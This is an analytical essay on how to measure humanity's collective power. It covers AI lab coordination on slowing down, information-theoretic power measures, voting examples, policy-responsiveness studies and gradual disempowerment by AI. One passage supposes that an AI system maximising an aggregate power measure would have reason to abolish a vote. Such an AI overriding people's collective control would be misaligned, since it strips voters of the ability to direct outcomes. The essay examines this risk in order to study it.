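In 2026, employees of the leading AI companies described their industry in much the same terms as the players in these experiments. Their July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatories when thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

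There is a combination of actions by AI companies that would slow the field. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the companies could in theory slow their progress at any time, but that competition pushes them to continue and their proposals depend on collaboration. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does.

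The companies' statements suggest a more tractable problem. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). If all the companies feel this way, they resemble the students facing a 90% risk, who would gladly pay if they could be sure of the others, and a reliable way to check on one another might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, they would also need enforcement. A company can easily say that it would stop if its rivals did, so the statement is weak evidence about which situation they are in.

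Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separates what one company can do alone from what requires the others in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, which would also help verify any later agreement. Limits on the rate of progress would require coordination across the industry and, because of legal obstacles, government support in some cases. A further step would require agreement with authoritarian governments.

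Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, rejects a general pause and outlines legislation instead. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the plan would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The wait Anthropic accepts alone is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one its chief executive proposes for every company. This is only a rough guide to what coordination would add, since Anthropic chose the 14 days and could have chosen more.

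A lawsuit shows how a group might lose the means to coordinate while every possible action stays open. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object to the agreement, not to each company deciding separately to slow its own work. If the subscribers won, each company could still slow down, and all four might happen to do so at once. A measure of power that only counts the available combinations of actions would therefore show no loss. But antitrust law exists because companies that agree can do things, such as keeping prices high, that they can't reliably do when each decides alone. This suggests that coordination adds to a group's power.

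It is disputed how far the law lets AI companies work together on safety. The companies have sought a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes four routes.

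Critics also question whose power an agreement would increase. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismisses Amodei's legislation as "regulatory capture" that large companies can afford and small ones can't. OpenAI itself argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These objections are compatible with treating coordination as power. If four companies could jointly set the pace of AI, they would have gained power over everyone else, and humanity would share in that power only to the extent that the public could direct the companies.

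Nobody knows how much slowing would be enough, either. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one has worked out what pacing means or how to carry it out. The chip experiments suggest that voluntary pledges are least likely to hold when the threshold is unknown. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and two months later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei has concluded that only a legal mandate can make every company comply. The players in the chip game had no such remedy. A legislature can require companies to follow a plan that they would otherwise have no reason to keep, but only companies in its jurisdiction, and some of the competitors are in China.

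## Counting reachable outcomes or counting goals the group can attain

A group that coordinates perfectly may still have power only over things that nobody in it cares about. Channel capacity includes power of this kind, so the 8 billion bits humanity gets from each person choosing which shoe to put on first count as much as any others. Heitzig and Potham count attainable goals instead. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how the two kinds of measure are related for a single person, and much of the proof also applies to a group whose members share a goal.

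### From attaining goals to having influence

The proof relies on what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation, the number of bits an observer learns, on average, about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a person wants one of four things, and the observer thinks all four equally likely. Goal revelation is 2 bits if the observer can always tell from events which one she was pursuing, and 0 if events would have been the same whatever she wanted.

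Writing G for the goal, A for the person's actions and W for the course of events, the result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B\;\le\; I(G;W)\;\le\; I(A\to W)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}$$

The second term is goal revelation and the last is empowerment. The first, B, is a floor that depends on individual power, the measure built from how well a person could attain each of her possible goals. If she usually attains the goal she pursues, an observer can usually identify it by checking which one she attained. With N possible goals, no two of which she can attain together, the observer is wrong with a probability of at most e = 1 − 2^I/N, where I is her individual power. A standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this error rate into bits:

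$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1)$$

If e is no lower than the error rate of random guessing, B is 0. For someone who can attain either of two goals 90% of the time, when ζ, the exponent that rewards reliability, is 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 0.53 bits.

The third term is the information that her actions pass to the course of events when she acts as she actually would. It is at least as large as goal revelation, because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. Empowerment is at least as large as the third term, because it is the maximum of this information over all ways of acting, including hers. So someone who can reliably attain any of her goals must have a good deal of empowerment.

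### Influence that attains nothing

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and also has a board of seven switches. A robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both. If the switches work, she can flip one of them or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the doors work, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the switches, although she could then reach none of her goals. Goal revelation would be 0 with working switches, because pushing a door would do nothing, and 2 bits with working doors.

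She might use the switches to spell out which room she wants. That would reveal her goal without getting her through the door.

The converse of the middle link does not hold when people act at random. Someone who picks a door by tossing a coin visibly affects events, but an observer learns nothing from her choice about what she wants.

Goal revelation can also be high when nobody attains anything. Suppose a drinks machine with buttons for tea and coffee works 90% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wires, each button delivers the other drink or nothing. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about what people wanted, but everyone's chance of getting the right drink has fallen from 90% to zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no such relabelling of goals and results changes goal revelation.

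The proof assumes that people keep behaving as before. Real customers would soon learn to press the other button, so the problem is most serious when people decide only once or when the wiring keeps changing.

Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour. If a person could have any of a hundred goals, but these produce only two kinds of behaviour, observing her behaviour reveals at most one bit about which goal she has. Similarly, a vote for one of two candidates reveals at most one bit about what the voter hopes for, however many different hopes voters have.

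### How often the measures agree

These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In each state a person chose among eight actions, random probabilities linked every action to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits.

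The state with the most goal revelation also had the most empowerment in 57.8% of environments and the highest floor in 41.8%. The floor rises with individual power in these environments, so 41.8% is also how often the state with the most goal revelation had the most individual power.

Two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. The measures were also close when they disagreed. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

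But the environments made the two measures more likely to agree, as the paper notes. They contained no switches that nobody cared about and no crossed wires. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the numbers of actions and goals grew, from 0.86 with four actions and three goals to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight goals. A society has far more of both, so the simulations give little reason to use capacity as a stand-in for the ability to attain goals.

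### When a group shares a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave open the case of several people. The simplest extension is to a group whose members all pursue the same goal. One can then treat their combined actions as a single action, and the proof still holds with joint capacity in place of empowerment.

Goal revelation can exceed total capacity. For example, the lamp that is reliable only if Anna's and Ben's switches match has a total capacity of only 0.5 bits. If both want it lit, both put their switches up, and if both want it dark, both put them down. They always succeed, so goal revelation is 1 bit. Their shared goal acts as a common signal that nobody needs to send. There is also less doubt here about who has the extra half bit of power, because the signal is what Anna and Ben want.

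Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar in a footnote. One could define any group's power by its capability to attain collective goals, then base the aggregate for a population on the powers of all its groups. They don't say what a collective goal is or what it would mean for a group to pursue one.

An ordinary goal such as "the river is clean" can belong to one person or to a whole town, and it becomes collective when the town pursues it.

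Heitzig and Potham's model of human behaviour offers one way to make this precise. Their calculation of an individual's capability averages over everyone else's possible goals. To calculate a group's capability, one could give all its members the same goal and average only over the goals of outsiders. Humanity has no human outsiders, so its calculation would not need this average.

### Whether a mere collection can pursue anything

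People can share a goal without pursuing it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* quotes the philosopher John Searle's description of mere aggregation as "a sequence of individual acts that happen to converge on a common goal". If pursuing a goal as a group requires more than this, a mere collection of people can't do it, and its power over collective goals is undefined.

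Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, holds that an unorganised group can have abilities even if it cannot make decisions. It is able to produce an outcome if each member can perform actions that belong to a pattern of behaviour that would robustly produce it. For example, thousands of walkers can wear a path through a forest without any plan, and humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable. Fifty philosophers at a conference are not able to hit fifty bull's-eyes, because they could succeed only by a fluke.

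Collins doesn't require anyone to aim at the outcome. People who buy milk can standardise its price without thinking about the market, and some prices may settle only if nobody tries to influence them. Collins rejects the philosopher Sean Aas's view that a group is able to do what it would do if it tried, and that all its members trying is enough for the group to try.

Power over collective goals is much closer to Aas's view, because it depends on what would happen if the members pursued the goal. This dependence seems right for a measure of control, since people who can bring about a price only by not aiming at it affect the price but don't control it. Aas's view also allows a mere collection of people to pursue a goal, in the undemanding sense that each member pursues it.

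But what a group can do also depends on what its members know about each other. In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) asks whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. It had weapons, training and access to him. But any soldier who began to organise a coup would probably have confided in an informant and been killed. Lawford-Smith concludes that the army probably lacked the ability, because its members couldn't do their parts.

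Suppose every soldier had wanted a coup. The chance of success might have been large if they all knew that the others wanted it too, but small if none of them did. A measure of collective power therefore has to specify whether the members know that they share the goal. To measure the control a group actually has, one should assume only the knowledge that its members could realistically obtain. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that even loosely structured groups can have obligations. Its examples probably include the German army and perhaps the people of the whole world.

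### Possible goals instead of actual ones

The measure depends only on how likely the group would be to attain each possible goal if its members shared it. It therefore applies even if the members disagree about everything, and nobody has to work out what the group actually wants. This is a large advantage, because List and Pettit's theorem shows how hard it can be to combine members' judgments, and humanity has no procedure for doing so.

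For the same reason, the measure doesn't capture what happens when members disagree. If five people vote on a motion that needs all five votes, together they can pass or block it, so they have 1 bit of power over the result, just as under majority rule. They also have 1 bit if one of them is a dictator, because the dictator shares whatever goal the group is given. The rules differ in the power they give smaller groups. Under majority rule, any three of the five can decide the result, but under a dictator only groups that include the dictator can.

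### The vote of 101 people, measured by goals

Counting collective goals makes a great difference to the measured empowerment of 101 people who decide a question by majority vote. The figures for this vote were calculated for this report from Heitzig and Potham's formulas. Nobody has checked them independently, and they should be checked before anyone relies on them.

Suppose each person has two possible goals, that the motion passes and that it fails. Let ζ be 2, ignore delay, and assume that the other 100 people vote by tossing fair coins. A person who votes for the result she wants gets it with probability (1 + ψ)/2 ≈ 0.540, where ψ is again the 8% chance that the others split evenly. Her individual power is

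$$I=\log_2\left(0.540^2+0.540^2\right)\approx-0.78\text{ bits}$$

If all 101 people want the motion to pass, it passes, and if they all want it to fail, it fails. The group's power is therefore log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit.

Suppose officials abolish voting and decide that the motion will always pass. One goal is then certain and the other impossible, so each person's individual power rises by 0.78 bits to log₂(1² + 0²) = 0, while the group's power falls from 1 bit to 0. If the officials toss a coin instead, each goal has a probability of one half, and both individual and group power fall to −1 bit.

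| How the group's question is settled | Individual power (bits) | Group's power (bits) | Goal revelation, one person (bits) | Goal revelation, group (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −0.78 | 1 | 0.0046 | 1 |
| Result fixed in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote, loser declared the winner | −1.24 | −∞ | 0.0046 | 1 |

Goal revelation falls when officials fix the result or decide it by coin toss. But it stays the same if they count the votes and announce the losing side as the winner, because the announcement still shows what people voted for. By the group power measure, that change is a total loss.

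### Why losing the vote looks like a gain

Individual power rises because, when ζ is 2, one certain goal counts for more than two goals that are each slightly more likely than not. Heitzig and Potham require ζ to be above 1 to reward reliable control. Fixing the result of a vote makes one outcome perfectly reliable but leaves people with no choice.

They interpret a score of 0 for a fixed outcome as meaning that neither the person nor nature has any power over it, and a negative score as meaning that nature has more power than the person. For one voter, the other 100 people are part of nature. Abolishing the vote raises her score because it removes their much larger influence over the result along with her small one. The group's score doesn't rise in this way, because the other voters belong to the group.

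The measure also counts successes that a person did nothing to bring about. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes Keith Dowding's view that an actor's luck varies with what other people want, while the actor's power does not. If officials fix the result so that the motion passes, someone who wants it to pass gets her way only by luck.

All of this is consistent with the chain of inequalities. The floor B is 0 whenever individual power is 0 or less, so individual power can rise from −0.78 to 0 while goal revelation falls.

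A smaller ζ would reverse the result in this example. Individual power before the change is 1 + ζ log₂ 0.540, which is positive if ζ is below about 1.12. Losing the vote then correctly counts as a loss. But the threshold approaches 1 as the electorate grows, and with eight billion voters it is about 1.00001. Since ζ has to be above 1, almost any permitted value would make each person's power rise if humanity lost such a vote.

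The direction of the change also depends on how well the modeller can predict the officials. Abolishing the vote raises everyone's individual power if the model gives either result a probability above about 70%, and lowers it otherwise. With eight billion voters, the threshold is about 50.2%. A slightly better forecast could therefore change whether people seem to have gained or lost power.

When ξ, the aversion to inequality, is 1, fixing the result of the vote raises Heitzig and Potham's aggregate of individual powers by the same 0.78 bits. An AI system that maximises this aggregate would therefore have a reason to abolish the vote. Heitzig and Potham advise against fully maximising their measures because they expect them to miss some important aspects of power.

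Counting goals gives a better result in the coin-toss case. If humanity replaced its vote with a coin toss, each of eight billion people would lose about 0.00003 bits. With ξ at 1 and everyone starting with equal power, about 285,000 people would each need a new lamp to offset the loss. If we measure individual power by capacity instead, one new lamp is enough to offset it.

### What the calculation leaves out

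The calculation assumes that people vote for what they want without mistakes, that there is only one vote, and that its result affects none of their other goals. If a fixed result made it harder to find a job or speak freely, individual power could fall. Several independent votes would only multiply the figures by the number of votes, so ten votes would give each person −7.8 bits and the group 10 bits.

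Heitzig and Potham's axioms require averaging over the other voters' two possible goals, which amounts to treating those voters as fair coins if both goals are equally likely. Real voters are more predictable. If each of the other 100 people votes yes 60% of the time, individual power starts at about −0.05 bits. When officials fix the result, individual power rises very little, but the group still loses a full bit.

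Ignoring delay doesn't affect whether each score rises or falls, provided the decision takes equally long in each case. Leaving out the present state departs further from Heitzig and Potham, who prevent negative scores by requiring every state to belong to some possible goal. But individual and group power still move in opposite directions if "the question is still open" counts as a third goal, already attained. Each person's power rises from 0.66 bits before the vote to 1 bit if officials have fixed the result, while the group's falls from 1.58 bits to 1 bit.

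Adding goals about the process, such as "the motion passes by a fair vote", would not solve the problem. The measure treats all goals alike, so "officials impose the motion" would have to count equally. After the change, that goal would be certain to be attained, and individual power would again be 0.

### Counting the power of every group

Collective goals are a better solution because even small groups do much better than individuals in the vote. Eleven people who want the same result get it about 88% of the time if the other 90 vote by coin toss, which gives the group a score of 0.62 bits. Groups of up to five have negative scores and seem to gain when officials fix the result, while groups of six or more lose.

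Nearly all possible groups among 101 people have far more than six members. If one applies Heitzig and Potham's aggregation formula to every group, following their footnote, with ξ = 1, the aggregate falls by almost exactly 1 bit when officials fix the result. But 101 people can form about 2.5 × 10³⁰ groups, and the formula would count the same votes in a huge number of them, so anyone using this method in practice would have to choose which groups to include.

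## What can be measured in real societies

We can calculate the capacity of switches, doors and ballots because we know exactly how they work. To do the same for a real society, we would need the probability of each outcome under every combination of people's actions, including those nobody has tried. A council of 15 members with four options each has about a billion combinations. If it tried a new one every week, it would need about 20 million years to try them all.

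Measures based on goals also need a model of how people would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham assume an AI system that already has a decent model of the world, but no one has a model that good for a whole society.

### Why the record of the past is not enough

Suppose two countries have identical histories, in which parliament has raised the army's budget a little every year. The generals would accept a cut in one country but would seize power in the other. The two parliaments therefore differ greatly in how much they control, but no statistical method could detect this from their budgets, because neither parliament has ever tried a cut.

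People also avoid actions they expect to fail. Workers who think the police would break up a strike may never call one, so there are no failed strikes to count. A threat can also work without anyone carrying it out. If a government always gives way when a strike looks likely, the record contains no strikes, even though the workers' ability to strike has shaped policy.

Even when actions and outcomes vary together, the outcomes may be influencing the actions. For example, a government may decide to sign a trade agreement and then spend a year persuading the public to support it.

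### What to count, for how long and in how much detail

The number of bits also depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose a parliament can set a tax at any of 32 whole percentages. If we record the exact percentage, the parliament has 5 bits of control. If it can also choose tenths of a point and we record those, it has 320 options and 8.3 bits. If we record only whether the tax is high or low, it has 1 bit.

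Measured changes in capacity are often more reliable than measured levels. If a treaty rules out half of the possible rates, parliament loses 1 bit whether we count rates in whole percentage points or tenths of a point. Random disturbances also limit how much detail matters. If a government can only steer inflation to within about one percentage point, recording inflation to three decimal places adds almost nothing to its measured control.

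The time span also matters. Voters who choose between two parties every four years have at most 1 bit of empowerment per election, or 5 bits over 20 years. But a pension reform may have no visible effect for decades, so a one-year study would find that the voters who demanded it had no influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state empowerment in bits per window of time, and warn that any estimate from real interactions depends on how one divides them into windows and which goals one lists.

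### Whether public opinion moves policy

Research on whether governments do what the public wants comes closest to measuring a population's control. The best-known study, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded whether major interest groups leaned for or against the change, and whether the government made it within four years.

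They then estimated how closely adoption followed each group's preferences, first separately and then with all three in one model. Bashir (2015) reprints the coefficients, where a larger number means that adoption rose more steeply with support:

| Whose preferences | Alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

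In Gilens and Page's study of US policy, average citizens' preferences predict policy when considered alone, but their coefficient falls almost to zero when the model also includes the preferences of economic elites and the positions of interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and many journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

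This conclusion depends on separating the influence of two groups that mostly want the same things. The correlation between their levels of support is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Bashir simulated data with the same correlations and a known amount of influence for average citizens. When average citizens' true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method gave an estimate near zero in over 20% of trials. Bashir estimates that a true coefficient of 0.41 is about 40% as likely as one of 0.03 to produce the published result. The result is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that average citizens have little influence.

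### What happens when the two groups disagree

One way around the problem is to look only at disagreements. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6% of the questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

But a group can get its way half the time without having any influence. Only about a third of proposals were adopted, so a group that opposes a proposal usually gets its way. When the two groups disagreed, the middle was more often the one opposed to change. If each of the 185 proposals had been as likely to be adopted as the average proposal, the middle would have got its way 53% of the time, more often than it actually did.

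The adoption rates are more informative than the win rates. One can work them out from the counts that Branham and colleagues publish:

| | Affluent majority against | Affluent majority in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Middle majority against | 143 of 616 adopted (23%) | 40 of 107 (37%) |
| Middle majority in favour | 20 of 78 (26%) | 385 of 978 (39%) |

A proposal was about 14 percentage points more likely to pass if most affluent people favoured it, but only about two points more likely (with a margin of error of about seven) if most middle-income people did. Each estimate holds the other group's preference constant. This looks more like Gilens and Page's result than the near-equal win rates suggest.

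It still doesn't show that the affluent caused the difference. Businesses, politicians or billionaires may want the same policies as the affluent and be better able to get them. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, doubts that families at the 90th percentile of income dominate American politics, noting that such a family had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

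### A paradox in the method

Gilens also tried to separate the groups by keeping only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns shows that this step can create a false result. Proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass at every level of support, and among the remaining proposals, they are also the ones the poor tend to support least. Low support among the poor therefore coincides with a high chance of adoption, which can hide any tendency for policy to follow what the poor want and exaggerates the influence of the affluent. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

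To test the explanation, Enns generated data in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence. Gilens's method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives for the real data. After Enns corrected for the paradox, the estimates were 0.30 and 0.34.

However, Enns concludes that even with the correction, these data can't show which income group policy responds to. When Enns simulated a government that listened only to the affluent, the corrected method gave about 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. It gave nearly the same figures for a government that listened only to the poor. Enns then looks at the public as a whole. Policy adoption rose with general public support, even after taking interest groups into account, and public support and interest groups had effects of similar size.

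In an exchange on a statistics blog, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), a questioner told Enns that proposals the affluent prefer are still more likely to become law, which sounds much like the original finding. Enns replied that if this is an advantage, it works differently, because it doesn't mean that policy ignores everyone else. An earlier article by Enns, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

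Evidence from Europe also points to a small advantage for people with high incomes. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) compared opinion with later policy on about 3,000 proposals in 30 countries. On average, 57.1% of people with high incomes wanted what their government went on to do, compared with 55.1% of those with middle incomes and 53.7% of those with low incomes. The gap was not related to economic inequality, rules on campaign finance, union membership or turnout. Persson and Sundell note that their data show only correlations.

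Whether a population can change policy at all matters more for measuring humanity's power than the division between rich and poor. A government could ignore most people's opinions in ordinary years and still lose office if they all turned against it. In that case, studies of everyday policy would understate what the population could do together.

### About a hundredth of a bit

The American data also allow a rough calculation in bits. A majority of middle-income people favoured 1,056 of the 1,779 proposals, and the government adopted 405 of these, or 38%. It adopted 183 of the 723 that they opposed, or 25%. The mutual information between the majority's view and adoption is

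$$h(0.331)-\left[0.594\,h(0.384)+0.406\,h(0.253)\right]\approx 0.014\text{ bits}$$

Here h is again the information in the toss of a biased coin, and 0.331 is the overall rate of adoption. If the government had always followed the majority, the figure would have been 0.97 bits. For the affluent majority, the same calculation gives 0.020 bits.

This figure is not a capacity, because the adoption rates come from observation. Calculating a capacity would require knowing how often the government would adopt a proposal if something outside politics changed the public's mind about it. The observed figure could be too high, because politicians and the media influence opinion as well as policy. A capacity is also a maximum over patterns of opinion, but taking that maximum would hardly change the figure, which would still be about 0.014 bits if the majority favoured half of the proposals instead of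 59%.

The estimate could also be much too low. It is based on survey answers, which record what people want but not what they do to get it, such as voting, striking, marching or standing for office. The calculation reduces millions of opinions to a single yes or no, and leaves out how strongly people felt. It covers only the proposals that survey organisations chose to ask about, so it misses any influence people have over which proposals come up.

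### Losing influence through many small transfers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which has done most to connect these questions with AI, argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create things and pass them on. If AI systems take over these roles one by one, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to correct them. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because each replacement may be sensible on its own and those who refuse may lose out to competitors.

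Kulveit and co-authors also argue that losses in one area would spread to the others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to protect their remaining influence. They think the eventual loss could be irreversible.

Some of these changes would reduce individuals' options, since someone who loses a job and has no other income can do less than before. But if the government replaced everyone's wages with an allowance of the same size, each person could buy as much as before and would have more free time, yet workers could no longer stop production by striking. In a factory of 100 people that can keep running with 70, one worker who stays at home makes no difference if the others all turn up. Together, the workers have one bit of control over whether the factory runs. Automation removes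 that bit, but a worker who expects the others to keep working loses no individual control.

A similar argument applies to the state. A ruler who depends on human soldiers has to avoid orders that most of them would refuse. One soldier's refusal seldom matters, so replacing the army with machines may leave each citizen's options almost unchanged while removing a check that citizens held collectively. Elections could also continue after officials came to rely on AI systems they could not understand or overrule.

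In culture, AI systems can give each person more to read and watch, and help them make things of their own. But people may have less influence on one another if most of what they see comes from AI. A measure of individual empowerment could therefore rise while the population's influence over its own future beliefs and customs fell.

### Objections to the argument

People might keep their influence without working if everyone held shares in AI companies or had an AI assistant that faithfully pursued their interests. The assistants could also warn people that they were losing control. This is a serious objection to Kulveit and co-authors' argument, which is weaker if people can see the problem coming and agree on what to do. But faithful assistants don't guarantee agreement, because each could correctly advise its owner to keep automating as long as everyone else did, just as each player in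 the threshold experiments could have good reason to hold back.

Another objection is that machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries over the same period in which far more people gained the vote. But those workers moved into factories and offices that needed them, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI leaves people with other jobs that need them.

It is also uncertain how much political influence depends on being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work but are powerful in many democracies. Governments funded by oil revenue, however, need their citizens' taxes less, and many are autocratic. Political scientists dispute whether oil is the cause, and Norway is both rich in oil and democratic. The evidence suggests that institutions can protect people who are no longer economically needed, but nobody has tested this for a whole population at once.

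### Turning the claim into indicators

Kulveit and co-authors suggest tracking quantities such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of widely consumed culture that AI produces. These indicators describe society as a whole, but they measure how much machines do, and people can hand over a task without losing control of it. For example, calculators do nearly all of the world's arithmetic, but accountants still control the calculations they use them for. A rise in such an indicator is therefore a reason to investigate whether people have lost control, but it does not measure that loss.

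In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors (2026) looked for harm to individuals instead. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. Such a study can detect people losing control of their own lives, but it would miss a population whose members all used their assistants sensibly while their institutions stopped responding to them.

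Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose an indicator that one could calculate from the records of a system in use. It requires two averages. P is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and K is how many of N possible goals a typical course of events satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. K/N is then the chance of satisfying a goal by luck. If all goals are equally likely, goal revelation, the information that events give about what a person wanted, is at least

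$$d=P\log_2\frac{P}{K/N}+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

Suppose users of an online service have four possible goals, succeed 80% of the time, and would succeed 30% of the time by luck. The formula gives 0.77 bits. If they did no better than luck, it would give 0.

Measuring this floor requires finding out which goal each person was pursuing. Unlike individual power, it doesn't require estimating what would have happened if people had pursued other goals. Like goal revelation, the floor can be positive even when people never get what they want. For example, it would be 0.42 bits if a service always satisfied one of the three goals that the user was not pursuing. Any report of the floor should therefore always include the success rate.

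Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the indicator for individual users, but one can apply the same formula to a population. In the American data, the user could be the middle-income majority, whose two possible goals are to have a proposal adopted or to have it rejected. If we weight the proposals so that the majority favours half of them, it gets its way 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The formula then gives a lower bound of 0.012 bits, close to the 0.014 bits of mutual information. This version measures the collective, though it treats answering a survey as pursuing a goal.

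This measure would be slow to show a decline. Suppose the 13-point difference in adoption rates between proposals the majority favours and those it opposes fell by half. Even a 50% chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of statistical significance would require about 1,600 questions from before it and as many from after. Gilens's data cover about 80 questions a year, so at that rate it would take roughly 20 years on each side to collect enough.

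### Designs that could work now

Simulated societies avoid the problem of untried combinations, because the experimenter can set every agent's action. With 100 agents there are too many combinations to run them all, but a few are enough to establish a lower bound. The experimenter could choose 16 coordinated plans, run each many times and record the outcomes. If every plan reliably leads to a different outcome, the agents have at least 4 bits of joint capacity, and adding more plans could only raise that figure.

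The researcher could then change one rule, for example by letting an automated official overrule the agents' votes, and run the same plans again. Measuring each agent's capacity as well would show whether the collective loss also appeared in the individual figures. Measuring the power the group could actually use would require agents that coordinate about as well as real people, which is much harder to ensure.

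Organisations sometimes change how they make decisions. A cooperative might replace unanimity with majority rule, for example. Researchers could ask members what they want before each decision, then compare how closely the results matched their wishes under the two rules. Coleman's index would predict how much more easily motions should pass under majority rule. But organisations often change their rules because they are struggling to reach decisions, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead.

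Random assignment solves this problem. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Benjamin Olken (2010) randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either at meetings of representatives or by a vote of all the villagers. Villagers were much more satisfied after a vote, but the method had far less effect on which projects they chose. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor substitute for checking what they can change. A version of this experiment designed to measure collective power would also need to record what the villagers wanted before they chose, and whether the project was built.

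Close referendums are natural experiments. Places where a proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like places where it wins 49.9%, so later differences in policy are probably due to the result. If narrowly approved proposals are in force five years later 90% of the time and narrowly rejected ones 10% of the time, the link from result to policy has a capacity of 0.53 bits. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the capacity is only 0.03 bits. These are capacities in the proper sense because the near-random result substitutes for setting the input from outside. They apply only to close votes, and a government may find it easier to ignore a narrow majority than a large one.

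Even a large majority may bind a government only for a time. In 1955, 83% of Swedish voters rejected a proposal to start driving on the right. Parliament approved the change in 1963, and traffic switched sides in 1967. Researchers measuring whether the voters got their way would therefore reach opposite conclusions five and fifteen years after the vote.
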